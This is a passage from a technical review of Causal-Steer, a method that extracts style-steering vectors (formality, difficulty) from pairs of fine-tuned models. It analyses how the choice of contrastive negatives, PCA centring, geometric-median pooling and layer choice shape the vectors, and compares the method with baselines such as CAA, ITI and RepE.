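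Rusak and colleagues add that the factors in real pairs rarely divide into those that stay fixed and those that vary freely. For example, cropping a picture changes position a lot and sharpness only a little. They therefore give each factor a concentration, which measures how closely the positive's value clusters around the anchor's. In simulations where pairs shared five factors more closely than five others, ordinary InfoNCE recovered almost nothing about the second five, although the pairs partly shared them.

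This matters for formality because formal texts differ in how formal they are. A court ruling, for example, is more formal than a polite email. If all the formal examples had the same layout, the pairs would match more closely in layout than in formality, and the learned direction could capture layout instead.

The same framework gives a version of the rule for negatives that resemble the anchor. If Λ⁺ is a factor's concentration for positives and Λ⁻ its concentration for negatives, the loss behaves as if the negatives were random and the positives had concentration

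Λ = Λ⁺ − Λ⁻

A factor therefore counts by how much more closely the positive matches the anchor than the negative does, and simulations confirmed this formula.

Rusak and colleagues also designed a loss that learns a separate weight for each factor. On CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy at identifying how an image had been altered from 57.7% to 80.5%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy at recognising the object fell from 90.9% to 88.4%, and on ImageNet from 68.2% to 59.0%. The researchers attribute this trade-off to how altered images are made, which can, for instance, produce pairs that fall into two clusters instead of the single bell-shaped spread the theory assumes. Uddin and Xu (2024) likewise observe in *DualContrast* that standard contrastive methods have rarely separated such factors in practice. The theory is therefore a good guide to what a choice of examples encourages a model to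 learn, but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it.

### Changing only the negatives

Experiments on writing style test the rule more directly. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) used a triplet loss to fine-tune several versions of the language model RoBERTa on posts from 100 subreddits, Reddit's themed forums. The anchor and positive were two posts by the same author, on the assumption that authors have a consistent style. The negative was a post by someone else, taken from the same conversation as the anchor, the same subreddit, or anywhere, depending on the version. Each version was trained on 210,000 triplets with the same anchors and positives, so only the negatives differed.

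One test of whether an encoder had learned style or topic compared an anchor with two candidate texts. One candidate had the anchor's style but different content, and the other was a paraphrase of the anchor in a different style. The encoder was correct if it placed the anchor closer to the text with the same style.

| Source of negatives | Negatives in the anchor's subreddit | Negatives in the anchor's conversation | Accuracy, all styles | Accuracy, formality |
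|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 1% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Same subreddit | 100% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Same conversation | 100% | 100% | 0.42 | 0.69 |

In every version, 56% of the positives came from the anchor's subreddit and 27% from its conversation. The rule predicts the order of the scores from these shares. When negatives can come from anywhere, learning the subreddit's subject lowers the loss, because positives share it far more often than negatives do. When negatives come from the same subreddit, that subject no longer helps, but the conversation's subject still does, because 27% of positives come from the anchor's conversation and only 1% of negatives do. When negatives come from the same conversation, neither subject helps.

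Content still strongly influenced the encoders' choices. Even the best encoder scored below 0.5, the score for random guessing, so it chose the paraphrase more often than the text in the right style. Untrained RoBERTa scored 0.05. Much of the improvement came from formality, and all three encoders scored below 0.1 on contractions and on digits used as letters, as in "nb3r".

In another test, where the candidates' content did not help identify the right match, all three encoders scored 0.71 at matching styles. The choice of negatives had changed how much the encoders relied on content but had not made them better at recognising style. Untrained RoBERTa scored higher on this test, at 0.80.

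Wegmann and colleagues also tested whether the encoders could identify which of two posts was by the anchor's author. The encoder trained with negatives from anywhere was right 77% of the time when the wrong post came from anywhere, but only 59% of the time when it came from the same conversation. The encoder trained with negatives from the same conversation was right 70% and 68% of the time. The first encoder had evidently relied on topic. This check matters because an encoder could do well on the style-or-content test just by treating similar content as a sign of a different style, and such an encoder would probably have shown a larger difference between the two authorship tests.

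Even when two posts come from the same conversation, their content can hint at whether the same person wrote them. If one mentions "my husband" and the other "my wife", they probably have different authors. Wegmann and colleagues suggest matching negatives by similarity of meaning instead, which would also work for texts that don't come from conversations.

### Paraphrases as negatives

Paraphrases control for content more strictly than texts that only share a topic. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that authorship and conversation labels can easily fail to control for content. In one triplet from the Reddit data, the anchor and positive both praise a Spider-Man game, while the negative asks about an Android version, so the positive shares the anchor's subject as well as its author.

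They had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 style features, such as formal tone, active voice or emoji. The sentences in a pair say nearly the same thing, but only one has the feature. To build a triplet, they take two sentences with the feature from different pairs as the anchor and positive. In half the triplets, the negative is the anchor's partner. For example:

- Anchor: an active sentence about adoring a leather handbag.
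- Positive: an active sentence about rising temperatures and tropical diseases.
- Negative: the handbag sentence in the passive.

This is the design with both topic controls, except that the negative matches the anchor's full meaning, not just its topic. In the other half of the triplets, the negative is the positive's partner, so the two have the same content and topic adds nothing to the gap. Patel and colleagues include this half so that the encoder also learns to compare styles across different content. It would suit steering too, because it gives the adapter no reward for adding topic or reversing it. Some pressure to shrink topic remains, because cosines depend on the relative size of the features.

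The encoder trained only on these synthetic triplets averaged 0.31 on the style-or-content test. A version trained half on synthetic and half on Reddit triplets averaged 0.29, and the encoder that Wegmann and colleagues trained on negatives from the same conversation averaged 0.22. The Wegmann paper reports 0.42 for such encoders. Its score is higher because formality and complexity make up 1,630 of its 1,830 questions, whereas Patel and colleagues count five features equally. Paraphrases raised the score for formality only from 0.70 to 0.73, but they raised the score for contractions from 0.02 to 0.22 and for digits used as letters from 0.03 to 0.28.

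Patel and colleagues then removed the formality pairs from the training data, along with the pairs for the other tested features. The score for formality fell only from 0.73 to 0.67. When they also removed related features, it fell to 0.49. Formality seems to consist largely of smaller features, such as long words and few contractions. Contrastive examples can't separate an attribute from something that always accompanies it, so a formality vector will probably also change contractions, which most users would want.

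These experiments all train text encoders, which produce vectors for comparing texts, not steering vectors. The closest to steering is a test in which Patel and colleagues supplied their style vectors to TinyStyler, a separate system that rewrites text in a given style. The experiments show that the choice of examples changes what a contrastive loss learns about style, but not how much of that change would carry over to the difference between a tuned and a base model.

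### Hard negatives and wrong labels

Choosing hard negatives can achieve some of the same control as matching topics by hand, without requiring topic labels. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) sets out two principles: a negative should belong to a different class from the anchor, and the model should currently place it close to the anchor. The method weights each candidate negative by exp(βs), where s is its similarity to the anchor and a larger β favours hard negatives more strongly. At β = 0, every candidate counts equally.

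The hardest negatives often share the anchor's topic, so using them makes the random design similar to the design with same-topic negatives. They can also match the anchor in length, layout or any other feature prominent in the hidden state, including features nobody has thought to label.

The hardest negatives are also the most likely to be mislabelled. Suppose 5% of the texts labelled informal are really formal, and that these have a cosine of 0.8 with a formal anchor, compared with 0.6 for the truly informal texts. With β = 10, each mislabelled text counts exp(2), or 7.4, times as much as a correctly labelled one, so the 5% receive 28% of the total weight. InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1 weights negatives in the same proportions, even when they are chosen at random. More than a quarter of the loss's push on negatives then drives formal texts away from each other.

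Robinson and colleagues work without labels, so they can only estimate how many false negatives there are and correct for them on average. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2022) describes the variant for labelled data, which picks negatives that are close to the anchor but have a different label. Causal-Steer could use this variant, since its texts are labelled by formality. But style labels are seldom perfect. Graduate students who checked the synthetic pairs in *StyleDistance* judged 92% of the labels correct.

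Extremely hard negatives have another drawback. Robinson and colleagues prove that if the negatives are always the hardest possible, the best encoder maps each class to a single point and places these points as far apart as it can. This is ideal for classification, but in a language model it is the collapse described in the previous section, where the hidden states lose everything except the style label.

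### Neutral negatives and the one-sided pull

A formal anchor can have a neutral negative, such as a plain encyclopedia sentence, instead of an informal one. If informal, neutral and formal texts sit at −1, 0 and 1 on the formality axis, a neutral negative halves formality's contribution from 2 to 1. If half of the neutral texts are about law, topic's contribution also halves, from 0.72 to 0.36, so formality's share of the mix stays the same. Its share grows only if the neutral texts resemble the formal ones more closely in topic. If 80% of the neutral texts are about law, as with the formal texts, topic's contribution is zero.

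A neutral negative also limits the loss to the formal end of the scale. Slang is absent from both formal and neutral texts, so the loss doesn't train the adapter to move away from it. Subtracting the resulting vector might make a text plainer without making it colloquial. With an informal negative, the loss covers both ends, but the vector may combine two different changes, adding formal wording and removing slang.

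Some attributes, such as toxicity, have no clear opposite, so the only sensible negative is ordinary text without the attribute. Most of the features in *StyleDistance* are of this kind. When a feature can't be removed completely, as with articles such as "the", the negative has less of it.

The loss is lopsided in another way, because it pulls together only the anchor's class. In the formal copy, formal texts move toward each other, while informal texts only have to move away from them. At temperature 0.1, the loss is already down to 0.0005 when the positive has a cosine of 0.9 with the anchor and four negatives are at right angles to it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions are at right angles to the formal texts, so the informal texts can scatter among them. The formal copy therefore learns what formal texts have in common but very little about what informal texts share.

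Also tuning an informal copy supplies the missing half, but the two halves may not be exact opposites. Formal texts might share long words and complete sentences, while informal texts share slang and typing errors. Reversing the sign of the informal differences makes them point broadly toward formality but doesn't make them the same as the formal differences.

Uddin and Xu go further and apply a pull to both kinds of factor. Their image model has one code for the object and another for its transformation, such as a change of pose, and they build positives and negatives for each code. A rotated copy of an image is a positive for the object code and a negative for the transformation code. For text, the equivalent would be a second code trained by pulling together texts on the same topic, so that topic information could be stored there instead of in the formality code. A steering method would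 still have to turn such a code into a direction in the original hidden states.

### What Causal-Steer controls

Causal-Steer's stated rule matches the first of the four designs. It specifies the style of each example but not its topic, length or source. Wang and colleagues write that the formal and informal sets "need not be parallel" and only have to contrast in style.

The argument that the loss forces the model to suppress content holds only for content that is equally common in both sets. Content that is more common in one set also helps distinguish the styles, so the loss does not force the model to suppress it. With the 80/20 split, random selection rewards the adapter for amplifying topic early in training.

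The formality and toxicity sets that Wang and colleagues use avoid much of this problem because they come from parallel corpora. When every formal answer has an informal answer to the same question, both sets have the same mix of topics, so topic contributes zero on average even if the training code draws examples at random. Good results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that the method works on sets with different topics. A direct test would skew the topics on purpose, as Xenos and colleagues did for a vector similar to the mean difference, but none of the main experiments in *Causal-Steer* does this.

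An experiment with a text classifier suggests how large the effect could be. The survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of parallel Bible translations in which researchers controlled how well content predicted the style label. A classifier trained where content predicted the label perfectly was 94.9% accurate on similar data, but only 55.3% accurate where content was uninformative (chance was 50%). A classifier trained where content was uninformative scored 87.4% and 86.7%. This skew is more extreme than most real data would have, and a classifier isn't a steering vector, but its training objective could also be met by using content in place of style.

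The small batches mentioned in the previous section also limit how useful random negatives are. With four random negatives and twenty equally common topics, the chance that at least one negative shares the anchor's topic is only 19%.

The formality data already contain better negatives. The negative for each formal answer could be the informal answer to the same question, or the informal answer to the positive's question, which is the other half of the *StyleDistance* design. This would need no extra data, but it would use the parallel texts that the method is meant to do without. For sets that aren't parallel, the closest informal texts in the base model's hidden states are an easy substitute, provided that somebody checks a sample of their labels.

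Better negatives would correct only part of the training in Causal-Steer, because the contrastive loss has only a small weight there, whereas the encoders in the style experiments learned from a contrastive loss alone. Whatever the negatives are, the supervised loss in Causal-Steer still trains the formal copy to pick up the usual topics and length of formal answers. Balancing the two sets before training works better than matching the negatives alone, because the formal and informal copies then learn the same topics, and what they learn about those topics tends to cancel when the signs of the informal differences are flipped.

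## From two tuned models to one direction

After training the formal and informal copies, Causal-Steer reduces thousands of shifts in hidden states, one for each example text, to a single vector for each layer. Each step should remove only what is unrelated to the attribute, but the filtering step, as the paper describes it, can remove the attribute too.

### One difference for each text

For a text d and a model M, Wang and colleagues first average a layer's MLP output over the response:

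f(M, d) = (1/T) Σₜ zₜ

Here zₜ is the MLP output at response token t, and T is the number of response tokens. Excluding the prompt tokens keeps the layout of the questions from affecting the vector. Averaging dilutes the effects of individual words and gives long and short answers equal weight.

Other choices of tokens can work better or much worse. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for three models from different tokens and kept the rest of the method fixed. Averaging hidden states over an answer with no prompt before it gave a success rate of 0.20. Using the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the answer begins, gave 0.48. They conclude that hidden states steer best when the model is about to produce the behaviour, rather than after it has done so.

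This is only a mild concern for Causal-Steer, whose answers follow their questions. When Ye and colleagues included both prompt and answer, averaging over all the tokens scored 0.43 and using the last token scored 0.25. Wang and colleagues also found that the last token steered far more weakly than the average. Still, the last token of the prompt, which Causal-Steer leaves out, looks worth trying.

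Subtracting the base model's average then gives the same-text difference, which is meant to cancel the content of d:

x = f(M_formal, d) − f(M_base, d)

The formal copy processes the formal texts, and the informal copy processes the informal ones.

### The first-order argument

Wang and colleagues justify the subtraction with a first-order approximation. If h(W, d) is the hidden state that a model with weights W computes for text d, and tuning changes the weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, then

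h(W₀ + ΔW, d) − h(W₀, d) ≈ J(d) ΔW

J(d) is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how much each number in the hidden state changes per small change in each weight. The approximation treats the model as linear in its weights near W₀. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difference is a "disentangled handle for controlling style".

The formula doesn't justify calling the difference "disentangled". If the adapter has learned some style and some topic, so that ΔW = ΔW_style + ΔW_topic, then by linearity the difference is J(d) ΔW_style + J(d) ΔW_topic, which still includes the effect of topic. The Jacobian also depends on the text, so the same weight change can shift the activations of two texts in different directions.

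For an input u, an adapter on a single weight matrix adds exactly BAu to the matrix's output. At rank 1, B is a single column and Au is a single number, so the output shifts along the same line for every text, but the distance and sign of the shift depend on the text. At rank 8, the shifts lie in an eight-dimensional space and can point in different directions within it.

The approximation fails when the weight changes are large, because changes in successive layers multiply. Suppose two layers each multiply their input by a weight of 1, and tuning adds δ to both weights. For an input of 1, the output changes by 2δ + δ², while the first-order formula gives 2δ. These are 0.21 and 0.20 at δ = 0.1, but 3 and 2 at δ = 1. The model's nonlinear activation functions add further errors. One could test the approximation by applying the adapter at half strength and checking whether the difference halves.

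Even when ΔW is large, the subtraction gives the exact change in the MLP output, x. But a large ΔW makes that change less likely to be a simple sum of separate effects.

### What a vector can reproduce of fine-tuning

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) uses the same kind of approximation to compare steering with fine-tuning. In most modern models, the MLP computes an intermediate vector m from its input, then multiplies m by a matrix W_d. A small weight change therefore affects the output both by changing m and by adding (ΔW_d)m. To first order, a shift in the MLP's input has the same form as the change in m but cannot produce the (ΔW_d)m term. A shift in the MLP's output can produce that term, and Causal-Steer adds its vector to the MLP's output.

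Causal-Steer measures differences in the MLP output, so they contain no direct contribution from the changes tuning makes to attention. In a small Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that MLP outputs had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole layer's output, and they recommend steering after the full layer instead. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect in either place, so the omission matters only when Causal-Steer measures the differences.

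Steering several layers can also count some effects twice. Part of the difference measured at layer 20 comes from tuning's changes to layers 18 and 19. If the vectors added at those layers shift the input to layer 20, the base model's layer 20 responds to that shift, and Causal-Steer then adds the measured response as well.

Steering cannot make some of the changes that fine-tuning can. A layer's output is u + F(u), where u is the MLP's input and F(u) is what the MLP adds. Adila and colleagues show that fine-tuning the MLP's output weights can change F(u) without changing u, whereas a linear steering rule applied after the layer has to change the sum u + F(u) as a whole. A fixed vector is even more limited because it adds the same amount whatever u is.

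Even so, fixed vectors can come fairly close to full fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues trained one vector per layer on six tasks and scored an average of 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The largest gap was 11.8 points, for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, a test of long nested list operations. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* reports a gap of 0.4% to 1.5% when small trained matrices replaced the vectors, which made the shift depend on the input. All these shifts were trained directly for the task, so the results indicate what steering can achieve, but not how well it would work with a direction found by subtracting two models.

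### Flipping the informal differences

The informal copy should shift texts away from formality. Wang and colleagues reverse its differences and pool them with the formal ones:

X = {x_formal} ∪ {−x_informal}

Flipping the sign of the informal copy's difference aligns the two directions and also lets averaging remove the shift they share. Suppose tuning shifts the formal copy by a + c and the informal copy by −a + c, where a is the attribute and c is whatever both copies learned, such as the typical length of the training answers. After the flip, the differences are a + c and a − c, so c cancels in their average, which is a.

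The c terms cancel completely only if both copies contribute equally. If 60% of the differences come from the formal copy, 0.2c remains. With a single tuned copy, as in the one-sided variant of Causal-Steer, all of c stays in the vector.

### The principal-component filter

Wang and colleagues model each difference in X as a shared style vector plus noise that varies with the content of the text:

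x = v + ε

To remove the noise, they use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They keep the top eight directions, the columns of a matrix P, and project every difference onto them:

x̃ = Pᵀx

In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduces 4,096 numbers to eight. The reasoning is that style accounts for most of the variance, while content noise is spread thinly over the many other directions.

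But in their own model, v is the same for every text, so it has no variance at all. The paper takes the components from the sample covariance matrix, which by the usual definition subtracts the average x̄ first:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

Since x̄ is close to v, C describes only the noise. The alternative is the uncentred second moment, which leaves the average in:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ = C + x̄x̄ᵀ

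*Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) gives an equivalent identity. The robotics paper *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) leaves its data uncentred because centring would remove the direction of motion that all its samples share.

Suppose v = (2, 0), with formality on the first axis, and the noise has variance 0.1 along that axis and 1 along the second. Then C has 0.1 and 1 on its diagonal, and S has 4.1 and 1. If we keep one component, the uncentred version keeps the formality axis, but the centred version keeps the second axis. Projecting v onto the second axis gives zero, so only the average noise is left, which is about 0.03 with 1,000 texts. The last step of the extraction scales the vector to length one, so this noise would become a full-strength steering vector unrelated to formality.

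The shared shift c can produce this kind of noise. If a = (2, 0) and c = (0, 1), the flipped differences are centred on (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their formality components are the same but their c components have opposite signs, so the centred filter keeps the direction of c and discards the attribute. Finding the components before the flip makes the filter keep the attribute and discard c, because the differences are then centred on (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The next table compares the options, with equal numbers of differences from both copies and a variance of 0.1 in formality within each group.

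| How the components are found | Size along formality | Size along the shared shift | Direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the flip, centred | 0.1 | 1 | Shared shift |
| After the flip, uncentred | 4.1 | 1 | Formality |
| Before the flip, centred | 4.1 | 0 | Formality |

The steering toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) has an option that resembles the last row. For each pair of positive and negative examples, it subtracts the pair's midpoint from each example, leaving them at plus and minus half their difference. The attribute then contributes a large variance instead of none.

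Keeping eight components makes the centred version less fragile, but not by much if they are unrelated to v. Eight random directions out of 4,096 retain on average 1/512 of v's squared length, which gives a cosine with v of about 0.04. If the top uncentred component lies exactly along the average, the top eight centred components are the second to ninth uncentred ones, so they leave out v. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* reports that the two nearly coincide in its data. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) cautions that this is folklore and holds only under restricted circumstances.

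### When centred components do find the attribute

The attribute reappears in the centred covariance if its strength varies between texts. Let x = sv + ε, where s has mean 1 and standard deviation σ. This adds a term σ²vvᵀ to the covariance. In the example, the variance along formality becomes 4σ² + 0.1, which exceeds 1 when σ is above about 0.47. Variation this large is plausible, since tuning may shift a court ruling much less than a polite email. With eight components, less variation may be enough, because v only needs to be among the top eight.

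The adapter's low rank may also help. If only one matrix had a rank-8 adapter, all the differences would lie in an eight-dimensional space, and eight components could retain them fully. Causal-Steer has two adapters, and each also changes earlier layers, so the differences can spread over many more dimensions.

Experimental results are mixed. Im and Li compare positive and negative texts without any tuned copies. They note that when every positive differs from its negative by exactly v, the mean difference recovers v, but the first principal component of the differences is undefined because the differences don't vary. In their multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B, the mean difference outperformed the first principal component on all seven, by 6 to 48 percentage points of accuracy. Plots for one behaviour showed the positives and negatives varying in a direction nearly perpendicular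 to the one that separates them.

By contrast, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used centred differences between a tuned and a base model's activations on the same text. The effect on behaviour grew with the number of components until it levelled off at ten, so centred components can carry an attribute. Whether they do depends on how much the attribute's strength varies compared with everything else, and the theory does not settle this.

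Whether Causal-Steer preserves v also depends on details that its formulas leave out. The PCA function in scikit-learn, a common Python library, subtracts the average before projecting and adds it back when mapping the result to the original space. Code that used both steps would preserve v completely, but the filter would not remove the noise in the average. Code that followed the printed formulas with components computed from centred data could lose v. The paper's wording does not settle which version produced the results, so this has to be checked in the public repository.

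The method steers well, which suggests that most of v survived the filter. Without the filter, steering toward difficult answers became only slightly weaker. Computing the cosine between the final vector and the plain average of the differences would be a more direct check. A value near zero would mean that the filter had removed what the texts share.

Even an uncentred filter may add little to averaging. Suppose the noise in each difference has 100 times the squared length of v. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts reduces this ratio to 0.01, and the average has a cosine of 0.995 with v. With only 100 texts, the cosine would be 0.71, but the filter's components would contain much of the same noise because they come from the same texts. Neither averaging nor filtering removes content that appears in every difference, such as a trace of the training data, because under the model it is part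 of v.

### The geometric median

Some texts may still produce unusual differences after the filter. To limit their influence, Wang and colleagues take the geometric median of the projected vectors instead of the mean:

m = argmin Σᵢ ‖x̃ᵢ − m‖

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. Every difference pulls on it equally hard, whereas each pulls on the mean in proportion to its distance, because the mean minimises the total squared distance. If four differences are (2, 0) and a fifth is (2, 20), the geometric median is (2, 0), but the mean is (2, 4), which is 63 degrees away from the formality axis.

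*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that up to half the points can be arbitrarily wrong before the geometric median breaks down. The paper compares the geometric median with the mean on the activations of 19 models. The two agree closely on 15 models, but on the other four, a few tokens with extreme activations make the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. In three of those four, the mean and median also point in clearly different directions.

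Causal-Steer takes an ordinary mean over each text's tokens before it takes the median across texts, so the median protects mainly against unusual texts rather than tokens with extreme values. Subtracting the base model's activations from the tuned model's on the same text gives some protection against those tokens, because an extreme value that is the same in both models cancels.

It is unclear how much protection a steering vector needs from corrupted data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the data for mean-difference vectors. Steering mostly withstood corruption of 10–20% of the examples. Replacing the mean with a robust estimator usually made little difference, and some estimators found no outliers. One method, by Lee and Valiant, gave clear improvements by reducing the weight of points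 far from the centre. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues did not test the geometric median.

They also found that swapped labels mostly shorten the vector and barely change its direction. If 20% of the pairs are reversed, the average is 0.8v − 0.2v = 0.6v, which points in the same direction as v. Causal-Steer rescales its vector anyway, so these errors would do little harm. A wrong label may matter even less at this stage, because the sign of each difference comes from the adapter and not from the text. A group of examples that all lean toward some other behaviour is more serious, and did change the vector's direction in these experiments.

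The median can also worsen the effect of a skewed dataset. Suppose tuning shifts every text by +0.5 along the formality axis, and also shifts law texts by −0.5 and sports texts by +0.5 along the topic axis. If 80% of the texts are about law, the mean shift is (0.5, −0.3), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the formality axis. The geometric median is (0.5, −0.5), with a cosine of only 0.71, because it discounts the sports texts as outliers even though they offset part of the law texts' topic shift.

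### Mapping back and normalising

The median m has only eight numbers, so the last steps return it to the original space and set its length to one:

v = Pm

steering vector = v / ‖v‖

Principal components have no natural sign, since a direction and its opposite fit the data equally well. Methods that steer with a component directly therefore have to choose its sign afterwards. *EasySteer*, for example, reverses the component if the negative examples lie farther along it than the positive ones. Causal-Steer doesn't need this step because it uses P both to project and to map back, so any reversed sign cancels.

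Normalising gives every vector the same length, so α alone sets the strength. It also discards how far tuning moved each layer, so layers 18 and 23 receive vectors of equal length even if tuning moved layer 23 twice as far. It hides failed extractions too, because a remnant of length 0.03 and a strong vector of length 2 end up the same length.

### Extracting a vector from a single adapter

A simpler version of the same idea comes from research on out-of-context reasoning, where a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that its training examples only imply. For example, a model trained to pick risky options may later describe itself as a risk-taker. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether the adapters that produce such behaviour were just adding a steering vector.

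One study trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B, some of them on a single MLP matrix in one layer. For one of these single-matrix adapters, it recorded the vector added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the pairwise cosines among these 40 vectors were close to 1 in absolute value. Although the adapter could have used up to 64 dimensions, the vectors it added lay roughly along one line, even on the unrelated passage.

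They extracted a direction from the 20 vectors of the training example in two ways:

- Take the first principal component.
- Scale each vector to length one, then average.

If the vectors lie on one line, the component recovers that line even with centring, as long as their lengths or signs vary. It therefore works when the adapter pushes some tokens forward and others backward, whereas averaging unit vectors would partly cancel them. If all the vectors are identical, averaging works but a centred component does not.

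Scaling each vector to unit length before averaging also limits the influence of very large vectors, much as the geometric median does. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the vectors, and the average unit vector gives the direction in which that total falls fastest from zero.

Wang, Engels and colleagues set the vector's length by projecting the adapter's outputs onto the extracted direction and averaging the results over the 20 tokens. This makes the vector roughly as strong as the adapter. If the component is reversed, the average projection is negative, which corrects the sign. Causal-Steer discards this scale, so the user has to find a suitable α.

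They tested both vectors on a task in which the model must infer a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. In early layers, the vectors matched the adapter, but they generalised less well and their results varied more. Neither way of extracting them was clearly better. A vector trained directly on the task did about as well as the adapter in early layers, so a good vector existed there and the extraction may have missed it. But they added the trained vector only at the function's codename and the extracted ones everywhere, which may explain part of the gap.

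## What steering with the direction achieves

Training and extraction leave Causal-Steer with one vector v for each layer. To steer, Wang and colleagues add it to the layer's MLP output z at every token the model generates:

z′ = z + α v/‖v‖

The coefficient α sets the strength and direction of the shift. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering shifts the activations at six layers, 18 to 23. Each layer has its own vector, but all six use the same α.

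### What the coefficient means

At α = 20, each of the six layers adds a vector of length 20 to the running total. By layer 23, the total shift is 120 if the vectors all point the same way, but only 49 if they are at right angles to each other. The effect also depends on the length of the hidden states, since adding a vector of length 20 shifts a hidden state of length 100 by 20% of its length, but one of length 400 by only 5%. Wang and colleagues report neither the angles between the vectors nor the lengths of the hidden states, so a coefficient that works for Qwen is a poor guide to the right one for another model. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which also steers style with unit vectors, multiplies the vector by the length of each token's hidden state, so the coefficient sets the shift as a proportion of that length.

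Wang and colleagues describe a positive α as steering toward complex answers, but in their worked examples, α = 10 gives the simple answer and α = −20 the complex one. The mismatch is harmless because reversing both the vector and the coefficient leaves the steering unchanged. However, a user has to generate some text to find out which way a given vector points.

In one of those examples, the question is whether electric and magnetic fields influence time and space. At α = 10, the answer compares curved spacetime to a heavy ball on a trampoline. At −5, it correctly explains that the energy of electromagnetic fields contributes to the curvature of spacetime. At −20, the answer sounds more advanced than at −5 but is less accurate. It mentions vacuum polarisation and violations of Lorentz symmetry, but attributes the effect of electromagnetism on spacetime to recent extensions of general relativity,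 when Einstein's own equations already include it.

Steering adds little computing time. The unsteered model generated 1.17 tokens per millisecond, and the model with one or two vectors generated between 1.04 and 1.16. With two vectors, the speed was 1.12 at α = 20 and 1.04 at α = 30. Much of this spread is measurement noise, because the size of α can't affect the speed of an addition.

### Choosing the layers

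To choose which layers to steer, Wang and colleagues tested all 351 blocks of consecutive layers between 1 and 26. They gave each block an average style score, with a penalty for output that collapsed into repetition. Blocks that start at layer 1 all score below −5, and the best scores are in the middle to late layers. They chose layers 18 to 23, which score 3.10, although two other blocks, 18–26 and 19–24, score slightly higher, at 3.50.

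They take this pattern as evidence that later layers hold more abstract information, including style. The scores for single layers don't fit that explanation well, because layers 7 and 18 score almost the same when steered alone (2.04 and 2.05). The late layers stand out only when several layers are steered together. Among blocks of six layers, 5–10 scores 0.64, 10–15 scores 1.64, 18–23 scores 3.10 and 21–26 scores 2.15. Early additions pass through more of the model, where their effects can build on each other, so the early blocks may score badly mainly because the text breaks down.

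The scores also change abruptly when a layer is added. Adding layer 17 to the chosen block lowers its score from 3.10 to 0.89, and then adding layer 24 raises it to 1.87. These jumps suggest that the scores are noisy or that the model is often close to collapse. Wang and colleagues do not report which questions they used for the search. If they used the test questions, the main results are somewhat inflated. They describe the search only for Qwen, although they also steer two Llama models.

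### Steering difficulty

The difficulty vector comes from Scale, a dataset that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cognitive-Level Adaptive Generation via Capability-Aware Retrieval and Style Adaptation*. All three researchers behind Causal-Steer worked on it. Scale has 593 questions, each with a basic, an intermediate and an advanced answer. Language models wrote these by rewriting one encyclopedia answer per question with vocabulary and sentence patterns suited to each level. The researchers then compared the three versions and revised any that differed in meaning.

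Scale is a parallel corpus, like the formality and toxicity data. The standard method uses two tuned copies, and none of the three tasks tests it on sets of texts that differ in content.

The test uses 100 random questions from ELI5, a dataset from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model always picks the most probable next token and generates at most 512 tokens. GPT-4.1 rates each answer from 1 to 10 for relevance, fluency, scientific accuracy and difficulty.

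Three of the baselines also add a vector. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses the mean difference, inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the output of selected attention heads, and representation engineering (RepE) finds its direction with principal component analysis. Wang and colleagues tested each with the last token's hidden state and with the average over all tokens. The other two baselines involve training. Weight interpolation blends two fine-tuned models, and ReFT learns a small module that edits hidden states. The next table gives the results for Qwen.

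| Method | Difficulty, steering up | Difficulty, steering down | Gap | Accuracy, steering up | Accuracy, steering down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, last token | 5.37 | 4.18 | 1.19 | 8.19 | 7.58 |
| CAA, average | 8.00 | 2.85 | 5.15 | 7.91 | 6.59 |
| ITI, average | 6.97 | 3.12 | 3.85 | 8.30 | 6.71 |
| RepE, average | 4.99 | 4.82 | 0.17 | 8.41 | 8.68 |
| Weight interpolation | 8.36 | 3.47 | 4.89 | 7.60 | 7.64 |
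| ReFT | 4.11 | 3.05 | 1.06 | 7.78 | 6.87 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 | 5.65 | 8.59 | 6.85 |

Causal-Steer has the widest gap between steering up and steering down, but the mean difference comes close when it averages over tokens. Averaging over tokens widens the mean difference's gap from 1.19 to 5.15 without tuned copies. Tuning, subtracting and filtering together add another 0.5 to the gap. Causal-Steer has a clearer advantage in accuracy when steering up, where it scores 8.59 against 7.91.

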